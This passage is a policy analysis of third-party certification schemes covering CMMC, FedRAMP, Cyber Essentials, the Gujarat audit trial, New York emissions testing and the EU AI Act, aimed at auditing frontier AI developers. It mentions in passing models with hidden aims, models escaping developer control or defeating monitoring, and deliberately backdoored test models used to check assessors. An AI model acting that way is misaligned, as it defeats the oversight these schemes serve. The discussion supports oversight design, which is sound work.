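Suppliers still faced some pressure after the suspension because their obligations also depend on their contracts and subcontracts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported on a survey by Redspin, a cybersecurity firm that assesses contractors, in which most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. Redspin's respondents may be keener on certification than other suppliers, but many companies had already spent money on certification, and a certificate can still help them win work from a cautious prime contractor.

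A supplier that spent heavily to be ready for November 2026 gained little over a rival that waited, so more suppliers will wait if the Pentagon sets a new deadline. The shortage of assessors may then return, because few people will train for a market that the government has already shut down once.

### Penalties for false statements

A supplier that lies about its security can still be sued under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

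The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against several defence suppliers. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had told the Pentagon in 2021 that its security scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In May 2025 Raytheon and related companies agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle a case about an inadequate security plan. Pennsylvania State University had paid $1.25 million in October 2024.

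These sums are large compared with the price of an assessment, but such cases are rare. If half of the 78,085 suppliers fell short and the government won ten settlements a year, each of those suppliers would have about one chance in 3,900 of being caught in a given year. If every settlement were as large as Raytheon's, the expected annual penalty would be roughly $2,150 per supplier. That is less than the Pentagon's estimate of the annual cost of a self-assessment and far less than the cost of fixing a weak network.

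The threat of a False Claims Act suit is probably greater for large companies and universities, because they employ more people who might report them and a false statement that covers many contracts leads to larger damages. At a small machine shop, the only person who understands the network may be related to the owner. The act could be more effective for frontier AI developers than it has been across the defence industry, because they employ many safety researchers with strong opinions. It would still need a standard definite enough for a court to decide that a claim of compliance was false, such as the score that MORSECORP misstated. It would be hard to prove that a model's safeguards were not "appropriate".

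### FedRAMP and products that agencies already use

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, which agencies use to store data and run software. It began in 2011 as a policy memo from the White House budget office, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The cloud company hires and pays an accredited private assessor, who sends a report to both the company and the government. Officials then decide whether to authorise the service.

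Schoemaker thought FedRAMP had met less resistance than CMMC because the government kept the authorization decision for itself and needed far fewer audits. It needed fewer because FedRAMP examines individual products instead of whole companies, and one assessment can serve every agency that wants the service.

FedRAMP authorisation is still expensive. GAO found in 2024 that a sample of cloud companies had spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million each on it. Many also had to find an agency willing to sponsor them, which is hard for a company that has never sold to the government. In March 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence of security and less on long written descriptions. That August it gave priority to AI services such as chatbots for federal workers. Automated checks can run continuously, which would deal with one of Davies's complaints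 about CMMC. But they cover only the service's security, so an authorised chatbot may still give false or dangerous answers.

The most worrying case is Government Community Cloud High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking for detailed documents on how the service protected data, and that the documents they received did not give them confidence in its overall security. FedRAMP authorised the service anyway at the end of 2024, with a warning to agencies. An important reason was that much of the government was already using it. Agencies could adopt the service on their own authority while the central review dragged on.

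Officials can approve a product with security weaknesses without being captured or corrupt. Suppose switching products would cost agencies $300 million, and officials expect the current product's weaknesses to cause $100 million in damage. Approving it is then cheaper, although the same officials would have rejected it if nobody had been using it. A supplier that understands this has good reason to win customers first and produce its security documents later.

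Frontier AI could easily follow the same path. Agencies are adopting models before any safety standard for them exists, and each model they build into their work makes it harder to refuse one later. College accreditors face a similar problem, because closing a college might harm its students. The government has more control over timing when it buys software. It can refuse wide use until the review is complete, or keep a second supplier ready in case it rejects the first.

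### Britain's lighter scheme

Since October 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for central government contracts that involve certain personal or sensitive information. The standard covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it and an outside assessor reviews the answers. The smallest companies pay a little over £300. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests of the company's systems.

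Even at that price, the scheme has spread slowly beyond government suppliers. In the British government's 2025 survey of cyber breaches, about 3% of businesses reported following it. The purchasing rule affects companies that want government contracts, and most small businesses never bid for them.

A favourable evaluation for the government in 2024 found that more than four in five certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. Their confidence is weak evidence, because a company that has just paid for a certificate will usually want to believe in it. British officials also cite insurance data in which organisations with the certificate made 92% fewer claims than those without it.

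That difference could arise even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose careful companies make one claim per 100 each year and careless companies make 12, whether or not they hold a certificate. If all the careful companies get certified and none of the careless ones do, the certified group will make 92% fewer claims. The certificate probably does prevent some claims, since the five controls block many of the simplest attacks. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare companies that the contract rule forced to get certified with similar companies that it did not cover.

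Cyber Essentials has avoided CMMC's main troubles because it requires so little. Suppliers fill in a questionnaire, which can be checked without a large workforce of expert assessors, and the £300 fee doesn't drive anyone out of the market. But the scheme was never meant to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, which is the attacker the Pentagon worries about and probably the one most interested in stealing a frontier model.

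### Lessons for AI and section 1513

In 2024 Schoemaker used the history of CMMC and FedRAMP to advise the government on AI contracts. He recommended sorting AI systems by risk and reserving outside audits for the most dangerous ones. He thought private auditors could do the technical work but officials should make the final decision. He also recommended that contracts require suppliers to report incidents and let agencies share the reports with one another.

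He also wanted the government to train its purchasing staff before the rules took effect, because the Pentagon had been years late in training its staff on CUI. The Pentagon seems to have repeated the mistake with CMMC. By September 2025, two months before the first phase began, 267 people had completed the introductory course. GAO calculated that about 113,000 would have to take it within a year to meet the programme office's target.

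Schoemaker expected private audits to work better for AI than for CMMC, because an auditor could examine a single product, as FedRAMP's assessors do, instead of a whole company. This is persuasive for something like Larkfield's disability-claims system but less so for frontier models, because some of the worst risks, as in OpenAI's July accident, arise inside the developer before there is any product to examine. An audit of those risks would have to examine the company's practices, as CMMC does.

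Certifying frontier AI developers would be more manageable in scale, since there are perhaps a dozen of them, while CMMC needed assessors for 78,085 suppliers. The assessments would be harder, though, because evaluators of frontier models often can't agree on what their evidence means. A CMMC assessor can check whether a login requires two factors, and two competent assessors will normally agree.

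In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a similar framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework covers risks such as model theft, tampering, supply-chain weaknesses and disloyal employees, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The Pentagon could impose it on contractors through its purchasing rules. Unlike the federal AI clauses already in force, which mostly protect government data and political neutrality, the framework would cover how well a developer protects the model itself.

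Cybersecurity certification is a sensible first requirement for government suppliers, because assessors can judge security more reliably than they can judge a model's hidden aims. Certification would not cover what a secure model might do for a paying customer, or whether it might escape its developer's control.

Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the AI framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity programmes, and it named CMMC as one of them. It set 16 June 2026 as the deadline for a progress report. Less than four weeks after that date, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's later phases, so the AI framework now depends on a programme whose future is uncertain.

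Under CMMC's Level 3, government assessors were to inspect the suppliers with the most sensitive information. They could inspect a dozen AI developers in the same way, so the Pentagon would not have to wait for enough private assessors. The harder problem is that a developer might lose little by refusing. The machine shop in the earlier example would give up all its defence profit, which may be most of its business, while Anthropic turned down a Pentagon contract worth at most 0.5% of its revenue.

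## What happens when the audited firm picks its auditor

Colleges, hospitals and defence suppliers choose and pay the private bodies that assess them. Critics of each scheme think this makes assessors lenient, but they can't compare those assessors with the same people working for someone else. Economists made that comparison in a randomised trial in Gujarat, India. A study of car emissions tests in New York adds evidence on how assessors behave when they compete for customers.

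### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant of the type studied in the trial had to hire a certified private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, then sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. A plant that broke its limits could be fined or closed.

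The scheme had several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could take on no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

The safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although proper sampling and laboratory work cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Some audits reportedly sold for $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports.

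### The trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left about half in the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
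- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

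Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

Bunching alone would not prove fraud, since plants might clean up just enough to comply, or regulators might have set the limit where most plants already were. But then the colleges' readings would have bunched too, and they did not. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to invent a reading just below the limit than to measure a very low one.

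| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop, because audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones.

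### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution a lot and still exceed the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

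The improvement came almost entirely from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. It is less certain than the change in auditors' honesty because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons not to cap those readings, since the plants had records of violations and their other samples were dirty too.

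The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Suppose such action costs a plant $50,000 and cleaning up costs $10,000. A plant caught slightly above the limit would expect to lose less than $5,000 and would keep polluting, while one caught far above it would expect to lose more than $35,000.

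### Which parts of the package mattered

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because every plant in the new system got all three. The researchers had too few plants to test each change alone.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new system, pay for accuracy and rechecks. Reported pollution rose sharply in the new system at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

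Assigning auditors, paying them enough and checking their work probably depend on one another to be effective. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone occasionally repeats the readings. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover laboratory tests has good reason to skip them.

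The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether it took a long and expensive trial to show that independent auditors are more honest than auditors whom the polluter picks and pays. He argued that the old system was too weak a baseline. It was bad enough that reforming a better-run scheme would probably produce less than an 80% fall. But firms very commonly pick and pay their own auditors, and the regulator had let this system continue for over a decade despite knowing that the reports were unreliable. He also credited the study with building the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

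### Extra inspections did much less

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial in Gujarat, run at the same time, which tested whether the regulator should simply inspect more. The regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits were random and mostly went to plants where they did little to cut pollution. When the regulator chose for itself, it inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. These choices reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters, and the regulator seldom punished the moderate ones severely. According to the grant summary on Grantome, the regulator had to inspect and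 threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

More detection therefore does little unless it leads to punishment, because a plant that will only get a warning letter has little reason to fear twice as many visits. But the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information.

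The two trials also suggest that an overseer should assign assessors at random, so that firms can't choose them, but should be free to send its own inspectors where it expects problems.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but drivers choose the station. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

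An emissions-testing station earns far more from repairs than from tests. Owners of one popular model could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. A station can therefore help keep a customer at little cost by passing a dirty car.

Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. About 93% of cars passed overall, so each extra competitor led to passes for roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had the largest effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

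Stations in busy areas might simply have had cleaner cars or more skilled mechanics. Bennett and colleagues tested explanations like these in several ways:

- **Fleet stations:** At 442 stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. These stations had no customers to lose.
- **Cars that are easier to cheat with:** A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators until the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
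- **New stations:** New businesses, which needed customers most, responded more strongly to nearby competitors than established ones did.
- **Luxury cars:** Their owners were less likely to switch stations, and competition did not significantly affect their pass rates.

Together these results make leniency the most likely explanation. But the paper acknowledges that it cannot prove cause and effect, because the study was not an experiment and stations choose where to open.

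The effect of competition was small. The authors estimate that nearby competitors accounted for at least 39,000 wrongly passed tests over four years, or about 2% of the number of failures. The estimate excludes any leniency at stations without close competitors, where customers could still drive to another station. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older test that was easier to fake, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently.

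The Gujarat trial left open whether fixing the assessor's fee is enough when customers can still choose the assessor. New York's system also suggests that it isn't, because assessors that can't compete on price may compete on leniency. Some states have avoided this problem by running the tests themselves. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 11 states with only state-run stations and 27 that licensed several private firms.

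### A dozen developers and no agreed meter

Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to other industries. Frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in at least three important ways: it has perhaps a dozen developers, it has very few qualified assessors, and no instrument can measure its safety the way a laboratory measures particulate pollution.

Random assignment can still help when assessors are scarce. In the earlier example of three assessors, Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would hire the one with only a 5% chance of exposing a shortfall. A random draw would raise that chance to about 18% on average, just enough to make honesty the better choice if punishment were certain. But Larkfield would have to do the safety work before learning which assessor it had drawn, because it could skip the work if it knew it had the lenient one.

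A market with few assessors might also make them more careful, since each has a larger reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues thought concentration could help in this way, but noted that even very concentrated markets in the United States had not kept reports reliable without oversight.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI evaluation. If an auditor in Gujarat reported 140 and the college measured 300 ten days later, somebody had probably made a mistake or lied. But two AI evaluators who disagree about whether a model has hidden aims may both be honest. Assessors paid to match the second opinion would learn to guess what the other evaluator will conclude, and a good assessor who found something new might lose money.

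For narrower questions, repeat checks could work better than they did in Gujarat. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test with the same questions and tools. The second team could also repeat an attempt to steal the model's weights or defeat its monitoring, if the developer hadn't changed its defences.

An overseer could also test assessors by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical design in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the overseer might give assessors a model deliberately trained to misbehave in certain situations. The overseer would then know what the assessors should find, which it usually doesn't with a real model. An assessor that passed this test might still miss a natural fault, but missing an easy planted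 one would make it a poor choice for real work.

The overseer would also have much less data. Bunching was easy to see in Gujarat because auditors filed more than 13,000 readings over two years. A dozen developers assessed twice a year would produce 24 verdicts a year. If the overseer rechecked 20% of them, an assessor who did three assessments a year would have about an even chance of avoiding a recheck. If the overseer instead repeated a fifth of the tests in every assessment, every assessor would face a partial recheck each time.

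### Who would assign and pay the assessors

Gujarat's pollution board adopted the idea in 2015, issuing guidelines that required auditors to be randomly assigned, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* adds that auditors' work must be double-checked. India's government issued national rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. A designated agency certifies, trains and monitors the auditors.

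For AI, a public office could keep a list of approved assessors, draw one for each developer and pay it from a common fund. The developer then couldn't reward a favourable report with more work or punish a harsh one by ending the contract. The office could also set a fee high enough to cover a thorough assessment. Some evaluators now rely on donations and others on payments from developers, and neither source guarantees enough money for this.

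The cost should be manageable. In Gujarat, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues called these figures tentative. Paying evaluators for a dozen frontier developers would cost the $72 million a year estimated earlier, and repeating a fifth of the work might add about $14 million.

The practical objections are more serious. An evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and drawing a new evaluator every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for complex audits. A three-year term would preserve the knowledge, but it would also give the evaluator and the developer's staff time to become friends. The overseer could keep the main team for three years and have a different team do the repeat checks.

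Developers would also want to reject some assessors. A firm that works for a rival might leak secrets, and one with poor security might let a model's weights be stolen. These are good reasons to exclude an assessor, but a developer could also use them as a pretext to reject a strict one. If only four assessors were qualified and the developer could reject three, it would in effect choose its own assessor. The overseer would have to decide each objection, under rules it had published before the draw.

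Central assignment also gives the overseer more power. A captured office could send lenient assessors to favoured companies, and an administration in a dispute with a developer could send a hostile one. A public draw would make this harder, but officials would still control the list of assessors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and poor transparency could damage auditors' credibility in India's national scheme.

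Side payments might continue in less obvious forms. A developer that can't pay its assessor can still offer jobs to the assessor's staff or give the assessor free use of its models. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the people who repeat the checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Their trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for such arrangements to develop.

If a contract is worth less than the cost of complying with its safety standards, stricter checking can lead a developer to turn it down instead of cheating, but not to comply. Suppose the contract is worth $40 million, compliance costs $50 million, and a developer punished for cheating loses the contract's value and pays a $100 million penalty. A developer with a 10% chance of punishment would cheat and one with a 30% chance would turn down the contract, so neither would do the safety work.

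## European product certification and the AI Act

A developer would find it much harder to give up the European Union, a market of about 450 million people, than to turn down one government contract. Products such as toys, lifts and medical devices must meet safety rules to be sold in the EU, and the AI Act of 2024 extends this approach to some AI systems. Private bodies write most of the detailed standards, and private firms approve many of the riskier products. A scandal over breast implants showed how weak this approval could be, and the EU's response gives some idea of the problems that stricter control of these firms can cause.

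### From the law to the CE mark

EU product laws set general requirements. Under the AI Act, for example, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but the Act sets no minimum test scores. The European Commission asks private standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard. A manufacturer that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

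Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that meets the law in another way has to demonstrate compliance itself, which usually costs more and carries more risk.

For most products, the manufacturer checks its own compliance and applies the CE mark, which lets it sell the product throughout the EU. Some riskier products first need approval from a notified body, usually a private firm. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a national authority must verify each firm before notifying the Commission and the other member states that the firm may assess products.

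Manufacturers generally choose and pay their notified body. They can hire one from any member state, and its certificate is valid in all of them. A careful national authority therefore has limited protection against a lenient notified body that another country supervises badly.

### The PIP breast implants

In 2010 it emerged that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017). Estimates of how many women worldwide have PIP implants range from about 300,000 to 400,000. The notified body for the implants' CE mark was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm.

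TÜV's job was to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design of the implants and monitor them after they went on sale, according to National Law Review. None of this required TÜV to cut open a finished implant and test the gel. TÜV also announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and the paperwork that would have revealed it.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 because PIP had gone bankrupt. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Her argument is plausible because a company that sells thousands of implants has to buy enough medical silicone to fill them. Suppliers' records are also harder to fake than a company's account of its own procedures. An AI assessor could similarly compare a developer's description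 of its training runs with its cloud provider's bills.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of TÜV. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. If they had evidence that a device might break the rules, however, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. This gave a notified body little reason to look for problems, because one that never read the invoices would rarely find evidence that obliged it to do more.

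The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. As Palmer and Campbell observed in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), this returned the question of direct liability to the national courts.

Those courts disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had rejected every claim, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A French appeals court reversed the Toulon ruling in 2015, but France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017. Women with the same implants, approved by the same firm, therefore had very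 different chances of compensation depending on where they sued.

Even a court that ruled for the victims could not have secured full compensation for all of them. If 300,000 women had each won the €40,000 that Schmitt sought, TÜV would have owed €12 billion.

### Stricter control and a shortage of assessors

The EU replaced its medical device rules in 2017. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority when it inspects a firm that wants to become a notified body. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application that another body refused.

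These rules directly address several of the failures in the PIP case and make assessor shopping harder. They did not change who picks and pays the assessor, which the Gujarat trial suggests is an important part of the problem.

Every existing notified body had to qualify again. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, authorities had designated about 20, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Each also had more work to do on every device. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and received about 2,000 certificates.

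The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, which could have removed devices that hospitals needed from the market. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their level of risk. Some devices may stay on sale under the old certificates for more than ten years after the EU decided those certificates were not good enough.

Some of the notified bodies that left may have been the weak ones the reform was meant to remove, so the fall in their number was not in itself a failure. The EU's mistake was to tighten the requirements for assessors and increase their workload at the same time, without first making sure that enough of them would qualify. The Pentagon had a similar shortage with its cybersecurity certificates.

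The EU is now loosening the device rules. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal to relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. According to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German testing firms' association, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn fees from those checks, but the PIP scandal is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

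### Which AI systems need outside approval

The AI Act imposes its conformity rules only on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment. AI that helps diagnose disease is a common example. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, hiring, public benefits and policing.

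| AI system | Who judges compliance before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, public benefits and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the developer fully applies harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | Usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
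| AI in medical devices and other products that need outside approval | Usually the product's notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | 2 August 2025 |

If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, sold its disability-claims system to a European benefits agency, the system would count as high-risk. Detailed rules would require Larkfield to assess the system's risks, test its accuracy and document the results, but Larkfield would attest to its own compliance, and no outsider would have to approve the system before it was sold. Authorities could fine Larkfield afterwards if they found a shortfall, so the system's safety would depend mainly on how often they checked.

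In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues mainly criticize the Act for letting an older product law decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. If that law lets the manufacturer assess the product itself, the AI is not high-risk, even if adding it has made the product more dangerous. For example, a hospital could commission custom-made diagnostic software whose mistakes might kill a patient. Most custom-made devices don't need outside assessment by a notified body, so the software would also avoid the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a stake in outside assessment, but anyone can check their point against the legal texts.

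They also found that some product procedures did not include an audit of the manufacturer's quality system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added this audit for high-risk AI in products but otherwise narrowed the rules. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

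### General-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that frontier developers build, and no notified body examines them. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks such as help with weapons or loss of control, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Great American AI Act draft.

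No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so the details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. But unlike a harmonised standard, it gives them no presumption of conformity, as the European Union noted in the amendments. The Commission can therefore question whether a signatory has done enough without having to rebut a legal presumption that it complies.

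Signatories generally have to let independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They choose the evaluators and can go without if a proper search finds nobody qualified. That exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can do this work. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper by TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's testing firms, and the testing company TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent checks on frontier models. It also calls for Europe to build up its own testing expertise, which suggests that such expertise is scarce.

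The AI Act's penalties are larger than anything in the US contract clauses. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Even ignoring the risk of losing market access, a $50 million safety programme would be worth the money if it removed a chance of more than 3.3% of a maximum fine. The Commission may well impose much smaller fines, which would raise that threshold.

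### A notified body that the Commission assigns

A clause in the 2026 amendments weakens manufacturers' usual control over their assessors. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly.

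The developer still pays the notified body directly, whereas auditors in the Gujarat trial were paid from a central pool. Direct payment should do less harm when the developer can't choose which body gets the next job, but the amendments don't require a random draw or repeat checks. The clause also covers few systems, because it mostly excludes AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and nearly all the other high-risk uses allow self-assessment. It will apply mainly to biometric systems, such as software that claims to recognise people's emotions.

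### Late standards and later deadlines

In 2023 the Commission asked for AI standards by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the first in July 2026, according to CEPA, a think tank. It covers how developers of high-risk systems organise and document quality control, and it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission recognises it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which many large AI companies already hold, is not a substitute because that standard was not designed around the Act's duties.

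Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the EU postponed them, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Developers of systems on the list of sensitive uses got 16 more months, and developers of AI that is part of a regulated product got one more year.

The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards and other guidance were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The law firm Paul Weiss pointed out that these dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. Developers may face a difficult few months if they have to comply before then. But many developers' employees sit on the standards committees, and they would have had less reason to hurry if each month of delay also postponed their employers' obligations.

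A developer that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can also keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would be exempt, but an identical one launched a month later might not be. Developers update AI products often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but the exemption gives them a reason to avoid calling an update significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

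### Few assessors ready for AI

In October 2025 Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that another shortage, of firms able to review AI devices, could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). After EU negotiators agreed on the postponement, Team-NB said that almost two years had passed largely unused. The provisions on notification had formally applied since August 2025, but Team-NB expected authorities to start designating notified bodies for AI only once further EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027.

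Cyprus made one commissioner responsible for both approving notified bodies and policing the market, while Finland divided these duties among existing authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Finland's approach uses people who already know each product, but may make it harder to hold every notified body to the same standard.

The device reform gives a rough idea of how long designation could take. Firms could apply from November 2017, and the first one qualified 14 months later. At that pace, applications that opened in early 2027 would produce the first AI designations in spring 2028, only a few months before the deadline for medical devices. Each device would still need its own assessment.

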